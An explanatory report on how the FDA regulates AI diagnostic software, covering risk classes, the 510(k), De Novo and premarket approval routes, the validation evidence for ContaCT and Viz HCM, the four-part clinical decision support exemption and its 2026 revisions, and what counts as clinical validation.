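# How the FDA reviews AI diagnostic tools: clinical validation, accuracy, bias and explanation

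## Devices, risk classes and the three routes to market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the safety of food, medicines and medical devices. If the FDA regulates an AI tool that reads chest X-rays or detects abnormal heart traces, it does so as a medical device, the same legal category as pacemakers and tongue depressors. Congress created most of this system in 1976 through the Medical Device Amendments to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA still regulates AI software under it, with later additions. The FDA authorised the first product on its current list of AI devices in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress. By September 2026 the list held about 1,600 products.

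### What makes software a device

A device is a product intended to diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate disease. Unlike a drug, it does not work mainly through chemical action in the body. The same product can be a device or not depending on its intended use, which means what the maker says it is for, and for whom. FDA staff look for this in labels, advertising and sales material. A program that sorts photographs by colour and texture is outside the FDA's authority if the maker sells it for organising holiday pictures, but the same code is a device if the maker sells it for picking out moles that may be cancerous.

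Software can be a device without any hardware. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes software as a medical device, which serves a medical purpose without being part of a medical machine, from software in a medical device, such as the code that runs a CT scanner. Many AI diagnostic tools are software as a medical device. They run on a server or a phone, take in images or signals from other machines and return a result. Since 2016 the Act has excluded some health software from the definition of a device, including administrative systems, electronic patient records and decision-support software for clinicians that meets certain criteria.

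### Classes I, II and III

The Act sorts devices by how much control the FDA needs for reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Class I devices need only the general controls that apply to every device, which require makers to register with the FDA, list their products, report injuries and malfunctions, and run a quality system. Class II devices also need special controls, such as particular tests or labelling, and the FDA knows enough about these types of device to write ones that provide that assurance. The FDA's regulation *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) places a device in Class III when the agency lacks the information to write such controls and the device sustains life, matters substantially for preventing harm to health, or carries a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

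The classes are usually called low, moderate and high risk, but a device's class depends on both how large its risks are and how well regulators know how to control them. This is why whole types of device move to a lower class as experience with them grows. In January 2020 the FDA moved software that points clinicians to suspicious spots on mammograms, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and dental X-rays from Class III to Class II. In April 2026 it did the same for devices that help doctors detect melanoma (FDA, 2026).

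Any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 is automatically placed in Class III, whatever its risk, and stays there until the FDA acts. A program that only reorders a radiologist's worklist therefore starts in the same class as an artificial heart valve. Two of the three routes to market can take a device out of Class III.

### The three routes

For **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the Act, the maker picks a predicate, an existing device that is legally on the market and does not itself need premarket approval, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the maker needs data showing that the device is as safe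 and effective as the predicate. The FDA therefore judges the new device relative to the predicate, and a cleared device joins the predicate's class.

**De Novo** is the route for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The maker has to show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The request includes performance data and an account of benefits and risks. Congress created the route in 1997, at first only for makers whose device the FDA had placed in Class III after a 510(k) submission; a later law let makers apply directly. The Act gives the FDA 120 days to decide. When the FDA grants a request, it authorizes the product and creates a new device type, with special controls if the device is in Class II. Competitors can then use the product as a predicate.

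Devices that stay in Class III need **premarket approval** (PMA), a route AI tools seldom take. The maker must prove safety and effectiveness with evidence on the device itself, normally from clinical studies, and cannot rely on its similarity to another product. Later changes generally need a supplement to the approval, unless they fall within a change control plan that the FDA has already authorised.

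The FDA uses a different verb for each outcome. When it first published its list of AI devices, it described them as marketed through "510(k) clearance, granted De Novo request, or approved PMA". Journalists and vendors mostly call all of them approved. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) does so in its title, although the article explains that 510(k) predominates. The difference matters because "approved" implies that somebody proved the product safe and effective on its own evidence, while "cleared" means that the FDA found it equivalent to another device.

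The documents behind these decisions also differ in legal force. The Act is a statute that binds both makers and the FDA, as do the regulations the FDA writes under it and publishes in the Code of Federal Regulations. Special controls are part of those regulations, so a device that doesn't meet them no longer fits its type and returns to Class III. Guidance is not binding. The FDA attaches a standard notice to it, and in the guidance on FDA's *De Novo request under 21 U.S.C. 513(f)(2)(i)*, the notice defines "should" as meaning that something is "suggested or recommended, but not required". A maker may depart from guidance, but it must then persuade reviewers that its own method is good enough, and most find it easier to comply.

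### How to score a diagnostic tool

The evidence in these files consists mainly of a few measures, all of which depend on a reference standard, the best available determination of whether each patient has the condition. The standard may be a biopsy, a later diagnosis or the majority view of a panel of specialists. FDA documents often call it "ground truth", but a panel can be wrong, and any error in the standard affects the tool's score.

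Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. If 1,000 patients have a scan and the reference standard finds the condition in 100 of them, a tool with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90% would correctly flag 88 patients and wrongly flag 90.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
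|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 88 | 90 | 178 |
| Tool does not flag | 12 | 810 | 822 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 88 out of 100, and specificity is 810 out of 900. The tool flags 178 patients, and 88 of them, a little under half, have the condition. This share is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the condition is. In a test set where half the patients have the condition, about nine in ten of the tool's flags would be correct.

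### ContaCT, from request to device type

The percentages in the table are rounded from those of a real product, ContaCT, made by Viz.ai. It searches for a large vessel occlusion, a clot blocking one of the main arteries of the brain. Doctors can often remove such a clot through a catheter, and the sooner they do it, the more brain tissue they save. When a patient with a suspected stroke has a CT angiogram (a scan that uses dye to show the blood vessels), ContaCT receives a copy. It traces the large vessels, measures how far the dye extends along them and compares that length with a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres. If the scan suggests a clot, the software sends a notification to a specialist's phone. Radiologists still read every scan as usual.

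Nothing comparable was on the market, so Viz.ai filed a De Novo request for ContaCT on 29 September 2017. The FDA granted it 137 days later, on 13 February 2018. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces the agency's decision summary in *DEN170073 · Viz.Al, Inc. · QAS · Feb 13, 2018 · Radiology*, and the evidence in it is modest. Viz.ai collected 300 stored scans from two American sites, about half of them showing a clot. Neuroradiologists read each scan to set the reference standard, and when they disagreed, another neuroradiologist provided a majority. ContaCT had a sensitivity of 87.8% (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and a specificity of 89.6% (83.7% to 93.9%). Both beat performance goals that the company had set beforehand, but the FDA blacked out those goals as confidential business information.

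A second analysis compared how quickly ContaCT and radiologists alerted a specialist. Only 85 of the 300 patient files recorded when the radiologist had done so, and in 44 of those ContaCT had also caught the clot. In these 44 cases, the software sent its alert an average of 7.3 minutes after the scan, compared with 58.7 minutes for the radiologist. ContaCT was faster in 42 of them.

Those numbers are impressive, but the comparison leaves out every clot that the software failed to flag, roughly one in eight. FDA reviewers acknowledged that the subset might be biased but judged the gap too large for bias to explain, which seems fair. To connect faster notification with patient benefit, they cited published research in which each minute saved before treatment brought an average of 4.2 days of extra healthy life. At that rate, saving 51 minutes would give each patient about seven more months,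 but only if every minute saved at the notification is still saved when the surgeon starts work. Nobody measured that for the submission, and the reviewers noted that what happens after the specialist receives the alert depends on the regional health system.

The FDA accepted such evidence because of the tool's intended use. Viz.ai offered ContaCT as a notification tool only, with no diagnostic output, so it did not run a reader study, in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without the tool. The FDA reasoned that, because radiologists would still read every scan, a patient whose clot the software missed would be no worse off than without it, and a false alarm would take a few minutes of a specialist's time. This argument holds as long as radiologists read the unflagged scans as promptly and carefully as before. The agency's list of risks that the special controls had to address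 included the possibility that alerts about some patients would push others down the queue.

On 22 January 2020 the agency wrote the new type into the Code of Federal Regulations as section 892.2080, through the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020). The type covers prescription software that alerts clinicians to "time sensitive radiological medical images". It excludes software that marks a location on the image or takes cases out of the reading queue. Every device of the type must meet the special controls, which include:

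- a detailed description of the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and its limitations;
- test protocols fixed in advance, and results showing that the device "will provide effective triage";
- enough test cases from important subgroups, such as disease stages and types of scanner, to estimate accuracy in each;
- labelling that describes the intended patients and users, the compatible equipment, the situations in which the device may fail, and the test results with their statistical uncertainty.

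### How a chain of predicates drifts

Once this device type existed, other makers could use the 510(k) route. Viz.ai also used it, obtaining clearance for a later version, Viz LVO, in October 2022. The Californian company CureMetrix used it for cmTriage, which prioritises screening mammograms. Because ContaCT was the first device of its type, the comparisons for the others lead back to it, either directly or through intermediate products.

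A maker need not compare its device with the first of its kind. The predicate can be a device that the FDA cleared last year by comparison with one from the year before. Suppose that reviewers accept a sensitivity two percentage points below the predicate's as equivalent. If the first product has a sensitivity of 88%, the second can have 86%, the third 84% and the fourth 82%, and no reviewer sees a gap of more than two points. These numbers are invented, but a relative standard allows this kind of drift in intended use and type of evidence as well as in accuracy.

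According to Innolitics, CureMetrix tested its cmTriage software on 1,255 stored mammograms, 400 with cancer and 855 normal, and measured sensitivity, specificity and processing time. That is more than four times as many cases as in ContaCT's file. But the study had no comparator, and processing time is how long the software runs, not how much sooner a doctor hears about a patient. The medical argument also differs, because ContaCT's rested on brain tissue dying by the minute, while a screening mammogram can usually wait days. The rules allow these differences because the FDA defined the device type by what the software does, without naming an organ or a disease, and its special controls mention improved time to review only as an example of effective triage.

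Special controls set a minimum standard for every device of the type. The maker of each new device must test its own algorithm on its own cases and report the results in the labelling, rather than rely on ContaCT's figures. This addresses the concern that devices reach the market only because they resemble earlier ones. The controls do less to show that the original benefit still holds, because a requirement for "an appropriate measure" leaves the choice of measure open in each review. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, lists reliance on predicate-based routes among the structural barriers that discourage rigorous evaluation.

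### A new type for heart conditions

The FDA was still adding AI device types in late 2026. On 10 September, *CDRH New* (2026), the news log of the FDA's device centre, listed a Federal Register order classifying "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". The order, document 2026-18612, put such software in Class II with special controls and took effect the next day, according to *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026). The classification had applied since 3 August 2023, when the FDA granted Viz.ai's De Novo request. Manufacturers have often been using a classification for years before such an order is published. Apple, for example, obtained 510(k) clearance for its Hypertension Notification Feature under the same regulation in September 2025, a year before the order appeared, according to RegDataLab's *SFR — Hypertension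 Machine Learning-Based Notification Software Class II*.

The first product of this type, Viz HCM, analyses an ordinary electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often goes undiagnosed. Software of this type suggests that a patient may have one particular heart condition and needs further testing. It does not diagnose, and the FDA excluded the detection of irregular heart rhythms from the type. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* reports a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1% in a study of 3,196 ECGs. The agency assumed that 2 patients in 1,000 have the disease. At that rate, the software would flag about 10 people in every 1,000, of whom one or two would have it, and the positive predictive value was 13.7%. Reviewers accepted this low value because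 the follow-up tests carry little risk and the disease is hard to find by other means.

The special controls are more specific than those of 2018. Makers must justify their performance goals in light of the risks of follow-up testing, study whether users misread the output, and warn that the absence of a flag does not rule the condition out. The test data must come from at least three "geographically diverse sites", separate from the sites that supplied the training data. The Viz HCM study used three hospitals, two in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem, Massachusetts. If those count as geographically diverse, the requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. The study did report accuracy by hospital, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

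Two more types followed on 30 November 2026, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). Both cover software. One type predicts how tissue will respond after ablation, the deliberate destruction of diseased tissue, and the other analyses pictures from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. Both classifications had applied since December 2023.

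### The size of the field

In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service put the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology and most cleared through 510(k). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list after the 4 September update, 76% of them in radiology. The FDA adds devices to the list in batches, and leaves a device for a later update if it has not yet published the decision summary, so the increase does not mean that it authorised 160 devices over the summer. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 81 authorisations in the first quarter and 86 in the second, 84 of them through 510(k) and two through De Novo.

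The list is also incomplete, as the FDA acknowledges in the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Staff find entries mainly by searching for AI-related terms in the public summaries and by checking device classifications. They could miss a neural network that its maker describes as "image processing software", so any total is best read as a minimum.

Most of these products will still need a 510(k). Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, petitioned the FDA to partly exempt four types of radiology AI, including triage software. The FDA (2025) opened the petition to public comment that December. Under its proposal, companies that already had a cleared device of the relevant type could have skipped or simplified the review if they monitored their products after sale, disclosed more about them and trained users. The agency refused on 17 September 2026,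 according to *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026). It found that neither Harrison.ai nor the commenters had shown that premarket review was unnecessary for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

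## The four-part test that decides whether a tool needs review

Harrison.ai wanted the FDA to relax its review of software that was plainly a device. Some other makers never face that review, because in December 2016 Congress used the 21st Century Cures Act to add software exclusions to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Most of the exclusions, such as those for billing systems and patient records, have little to do with diagnosis. The last one covers clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians work out what is wrong with a patient or what to do about it.

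That last exemption has conditions. As the law now stands in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, a decision-support function is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to "acquire, process, or analyze" a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on blood, tissue or another sample), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as an ECG machine.
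2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, whether about a patient or of a general kind, such as peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend the professional to "rely primarily on" any of them in diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

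A function that fails any one of the four criteria is a device. None of the criteria concerns accuracy, so software can meet or fail them regardless of how good its advice is.

The test applies to each function separately. If a hospital program contains both a drug-interaction checker and an ECG reader, the FDA may regulate the ECG reader but not the checker, though it may consider how the checker affects the ECG reader. The criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is only guidance. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026.

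### Images, signals and medical information

The criteria on images and on medical information concern the software's inputs. The FDA interprets "medical image" broadly to include CT scans, X-rays, pathology slides and even ordinary photographs that software analyses for a medical purpose. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements of a signal, such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, and a blood pressure reading taken at a clinic visit is generally not a pattern either.

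The FDA acknowledges that single and continuous measurements lie on a continuum, and some of its examples are close together on it. A program that takes the average number of steps a lung patient walks each day and suggests follow-up options can be exempt, but one that looks at five consecutive intervals between heartbeats, already stored in the patient's record, is a device.

ContaCT and Viz HCM fail this part of the test because one reads CT scans and the other reads ECGs. So does any other software that interprets scans, which makes up most of the FDA's list. These tools need authorisation even if they fully explain their results. The rest of the test matters for software that works with information already recorded, such as symptoms, diagnoses, laboratory values or a radiologist's report.

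### Recommendations to a clinician

The exemption covers software that advises health care professionals, including nurses, pharmacists and social workers as well as doctors. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, although under other policies the FDA does not enforce its device requirements for some of it.

The FDA also looks at the form of the advice. It accepts software that gives a clinician options to weigh, such as a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat. It does not accept a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", because it reasons that such software replaces or directs the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. Software therefore fails this criterion if it states that the patient has a particular disease instead of listing possible diagnoses.

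### Independent review

Makers have always found the requirement of independent review hard to put into practice, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, observe. The FDA's advice on how to meet it, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes in full, is that the software or its labelling should give the clinician:

- the intended use, the intended professional user and the intended patients;
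- the information the software needs, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that the clinician can judge whether it suits their own patients;
- with each output, the relevant facts about this patient and anything the software does not know, such as a missing or corrupted value.

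Most of this is transparency, meaning information about the tool in general. Only the last item comes close to an explanation of why the tool gave this output for this patient. The FDA adds that clinicians will find a recommendation easier to understand if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. Makers may use other methods, and some may need to run user tests to check whether clinicians can follow the basis for a recommendation.

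The FDA gives two similar examples of software that uses a patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies and rank FDA-approved treatments for a clinician. The program for cancer drugs is not a device. It also provides the full study reports, notes each study's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings from the drug's labelling. The program for depression provides none of this additional information and is a device.

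So explanation decides whether the FDA reviews the tool. The maker of the depression program could add the missing material and leave the FDA's jurisdiction without running a new study. If it did not disclose the program's reasoning, it would have to file for authorisation with evidence that the product works. Another of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. It is still a device because its maker does not disclose which inputs it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

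Congress replaced expert review before sale with review by clinicians at the bedside, where clinicians are able to do it. They then need the time and statistical training to judge a validation study. Experiments would be needed to show whether explanations help clinicians catch a tool's mistakes, but the statute does not require them.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA's concern about reliance is automation bias, which it defines as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". This bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

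The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the independent-review criterion, whatever its labelling contains, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to consider other information. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it draws only on the medical record. Software is also a device if it applies a scoring rule to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug.

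Some critics have objected to the FDA's rule on time-critical software because the statute does not mention time. But the FDA's inference is fair, because a clinician who has two minutes to act can't check the basis of a recommendation, even if the software displays it. The FDA has never defined "time-critical", however, which leaves the boundary unclear. Software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings counts as time-critical, while software that suggests intravenous fluids for a hospital patient from each day's blood tests does not. A maker with a product somewhere between those two would have trouble predicting how the FDA would classify it.

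### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 versions

The FDA published drafts of its interpretation of the test in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022, which many in the industry disliked. Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the final version departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced it without first asking for public comment.

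| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Fails the criterion on recommendations | Still fails, but the FDA does not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails the same criterion | The FDA has deleted the sentence, and several risk scores are among its examples of non-enforcement |
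| Medical information | What clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also other information, if well-accepted sources support its relevance |
| Automation bias and urgent decisions | Part of the criterion on recommendations | Part of the criterion on independent review |
| Disclosure to clinicians | Detailed account of the algorithm and its basis | Summary at a level of detail that suits the user, with the most relevant points first |

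In 2022 the FDA reasoned that a single answer invites automation bias because users are more likely to accept one answer when they don't see others, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The problem in practice, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), was that developers seemed to need a list of options even where good practice allowed only one.

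Under the FDA's interpretation, which has not changed, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the test and is a device. But the agency now uses enforcement discretion, meaning it chooses not to apply the device rules. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the agency did not read the criterion more generously instead. For developers, the result today is the same as if it had, but the FDA can withdraw its discretion if it sees a need.

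This leniency applies only when a single option is clinically appropriate. That condition suits software that recommends an antibiotic, because a patient's history may well rule out every drug but one. It is harder to apply to a risk score, which is a number with no obvious alternatives. Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide what is clinically appropriate, so developers make the first judgement about their own products.

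Gonzalez and Newberger call the 2022 disclosure demands "virtually impossible to meet", since nobody knew how much a company had to reveal about a proprietary algorithm. The new text lets makers describe their general approach and warns against overloading clinicians with information. That will probably make the material easier to read, but clinicians who want to check the software closely may have less to go on.

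Moving automation bias from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review seems to make a practical difference, although Covington, like Gonzalez and Newberger, treats it as making none. The FDA now waives failures of the recommendations criterion, so if urgency counted only there, the waiver might have covered urgent software too. Urgency now counts under independent review, which the FDA does not waive, so it still brings a product under device rules. The only change in the 29 January version was to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions, which completed the move.

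### Two of the FDA's own pairs

The FDA illustrates the new policy with pairs of products that differ in one respect. In one pair, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, and a clinician considers the result. The FDA does not enforce device rules against this product, but the same software needs authorisation if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA presenters Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the first product fails only the criterion on recommendations, while the 24-hour version also fails the one on independent review.

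The two versions of the heart-risk software use the same inputs and possibly the same formula, but they differ in how soon a doctor would have to act. That distinction makes sense as a rule about automation bias, but it leaves a wide gap. In another of the FDA's examples, software that estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant, the agency does not enforce its requirements if the estimate covers 90 days or a year. The FDA gives no figure between 24 hours and 90 days, and a maker who wants to avoid review has a reason to choose the longer horizon. A third version of the heart-risk software adds genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established, and it fails the criteria on images and signals and on medical information.

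The other pair concerns radiology reports. Software takes a radiologist's written findings, drafts a summary for the patient's report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation from clinical guidelines, for a professional to review and finalise. The FDA does not enforce device rules for this software. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA will regulate it as a device.

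The line follows the statute closely. There is also a safety argument for it, because in the exempt version a radiologist has already read the scan. A clinician can compare the draft with the radiologist's words in a minute, but checking an algorithm's reading of a scan means reading the scan again. The exempt version can still do harm if it drops a "not" or attaches the wrong guideline to a finding. The FDA addresses part of that risk by excluding from the exemption software that bases its diagnostic recommendation on information that can't be traced to accepted sources.

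### When the reason is generated too

Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results, and a large language model, a program trained to produce text, returns a ranked list of diagnoses with a paragraph of reasons for each and some references. The tool meets the other criteria because the input is medical information, the user is a doctor and the output is a list. The remaining criterion is independent review, which the written reasons appear to satisfy.

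*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), a paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, argues that such a tool fails because its answers come from probability calculations over fragments of words, which no clinician can usefully inspect. The reasons the model gives are also generated text, and they can be fluent and wrong just as the answer can. Its references may be invented, or they may be real but not support the claim, which a doctor would discover only by reading every one.

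The strength of this argument depends on what "basis" means. If it means the process inside the software, no current language model passes, and neither would most neural networks that work on laboratory values. Yet the FDA names AI and machine-learning techniques among the approaches that a maker of exempt software may describe. If "basis" means the clinical grounds for the advice (the patient's facts and the guideline or study that applies to them), a doctor can check those grounds however the model reached its advice. Most of the exempt products in the FDA's examples fit this second reading, since they apply published guidelines or match patients to studies. The mammogram example supports the first reading, because the FDA faulted the maker for withholding "the key variables that influenced the recommendations", and a language model's own account of what influenced it is weak evidence.

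The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) recommends checking whether a model's stated reasons support its recommendation and whether its answers stay the same when the question is reworded. A model that does well on both checks gives doctors reasons worth reading, but it may not have used those reasons to reach its answer.

The FDA has not settled how AI products can meet the four criteria. Its officials presented the January revision as a policy on AI, but Covington notes that the guidance does not address this question and leaves out chatbots for clinicians. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which collects opinions and sets no rules. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by October provider groups were lobbying the agency to make developers responsible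 for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups were discussing devices, but if they are right, their argument also weakens the case for an exemption that relies on doctors to check the tool.

### The case for the change and the case against

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced the new guidance at the Consumer Electronics Show as a way to promote innovation and investment in AI, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reports that he said on television, of software that simply provides information "like ChatGPT or Google", that "we're not going to outrun that lion". He said the FDA would not shut a product down over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. He seems to mean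 that doctors can already get such answers from general-purpose products, so strict rules for specialised ones would protect few patients.

The legal argument is stronger. The statute exempts software that provides "recommendations", and in 2022 the FDA read the plural as requiring a list. But most people would say that a colleague who suggests one drug is still giving recommendations. On this point the 2026 policy is probably closer to what Congress meant.

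The exemption is harder to defend for risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger, who welcome much of the revision, ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation studies to clinicians, but it does not review those studies before sale, and the exemption sets no minimum accuracy. The special controls for Viz HCM, by contrast, require its maker to justify its performance goals and to test at several sites.

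Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without the FDA permission they probably would have needed under the old policy. They add that explainable output is not enough. Someone also has to find out how much information to give a doctor, when, and in what form, because too little can hide a problem and too much can bury it or lead to needless tests.

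Lawyers tend to describe the change as smaller. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, and Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Both views can be right because they concern different products. Nothing has changed for software that reads images or handles emergencies, but the FDA no longer enforces the authorisation requirement for software that takes a patient's record and returns one diagnosis or one risk figure.

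Strict wording did not guarantee review before 2026 either. Under the 2022 guidance, then in force, a risk score for a specific condition was a device. Yet *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes NarxCare, a commercial product that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse for prescribers, as bypassing premarket review. The paper notes that clinicians may be unable to review the basis of the score, and it cites mounting reports of clinicians denying patients pain treatment because of such flags. Scores of this type, calculated from prescription records, have had little independent validation, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, which covers 2024 and 2025. One study found only fair agreement between such a score and an established questionnaire on substance use.

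Congress let the FDA take back an exemption and regulate decision-support software as a device if the agency finds that using the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The FDA must publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and then issue a final order. The factors it must weigh include how severe the harm could be and whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice. But the FDA must first learn of the danger, and only device makers have to report injuries and malfunctions.

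## What clinical validation means and how the studies are designed

If software counts as a device and the FDA enforces the rules for it, the maker has to show that it works. "Works" can mean three different things, which the stroke tool ContaCT illustrates.

**Analytical validation** is evidence that the software computes its output correctly and consistently. ContaCT measures how far dye extends along the brain's large arteries, so its maker has to check that these measurements are correct. **Clinical validation** is evidence that the output is accurate for the tool's intended use in its intended patients. ContaCT has to flag the people who have a clot and not the others. **Clinical utility** is evidence that using the tool improves patients' care or health, for instance that stroke patients recover better in hospitals that have it.

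A tool can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. Software could measure an artery's length perfectly even if that length were a poor sign of a clot, and an accurate clot detector doesn't help patients if the surgeon can't start sooner.

Analytical and clinical validation are hard to separate for many neural networks, because the network goes straight from the image to a suspicion score, without an intermediate measurement that anyone could check. Analytical validation then mainly tests whether the output is consistent. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an FDA draft guidance, describes precision studies that measure the same patient several times, either with the same operator and equipment (repeatability) or with different ones (reproducibility). Phone apps that analyse skin lesions are an obvious candidate for such studies, because a small shift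 in the camera or the light may change the result. The FDA does not expect a precision study where repeated measurements would harm patients, as repeated doses of radiation could.

The FDA normally asks makers of diagnostic AI for analytical and clinical validation but seldom asks for proof of clinical utility. In the draft, the FDA calls diagnostic accuracy the "key performance assessment" for these devices and mentions studies of patient outcomes as one of several options. Even for ContaCT, whose purpose was to save time, reviewers relied on published research for the link between faster care and patients' health.

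In December 2017 the FDA adopted guidance on these distinctions, written by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. It divided the evaluation of medical software into three parts: a valid clinical association (accepted evidence that what the software measures is related to the disease), analytical validation and clinical validation. Clinical utility was not a separate part. The FDA withdrew the guidance on 7 January 2026, the day after it relaxed its policy on decision-support software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). McCarty (2026) wrote in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* that the withdrawal seemed to fit the recent loosening of digital health rules. The opinion blogger techinhsr complains in *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered* that the agency invited no comments and published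 no replacement.

The withdrawal removed an explanation but did not change the requirements, because guidance is not binding. Makers still have to meet the regulation on evidence and the special controls for their type of device. They can still consult other guidance, including a detailed document on reader studies that the FDA lists as final.

### Valid scientific evidence

The binding yardstick is "valid scientific evidence", which the FDA defines in section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the FDA's *PMA Clinical Studies*, it can come from:

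- well-controlled investigations;
- partially controlled studies;
- studies and objective trials that lack matched controls;
- case histories that qualified experts have documented well;
- reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale.

The evidence as a whole must allow qualified experts to conclude, fairly and responsibly, that there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The amount of evidence needed depends on the device, its warnings and how much experience doctors have with it. The FDA does not accept isolated case reports, random experience, reports with too little detail to evaluate or unsupported opinions as evidence.

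Under FDA rules, a device is effective if using it as directed will give "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the target population. The evidence must come mainly from well-controlled investigations. Each one needs a clear objective, a way of choosing subjects that limits bias, an account of how the investigators observed and recorded results, a comparison with a control, and a suitable analysis. It also needs a standardised device, which for AI means the model must not change during the study.

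The four controls that the FDA names (no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment, and the past course of the disease in similar patients) suit treatments better than diagnostic software. For a tool that reads images, the natural control is a clinician reading the same images without it. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA's guidance on reader studies, also applies the definition of effectiveness used in premarket approval to detection software that makers submit for 510(k) clearance.

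Nothing on the list requires a randomised trial, or even a study that enrols new patients. When the FDA specifies which clinical data a maker needs to show effectiveness, it must also consider the "least burdensome appropriate means" (U.S. Code, 2010). This favours cheaper evidence, such as studies of stored scans, which usually cost far less than studies that follow patients.

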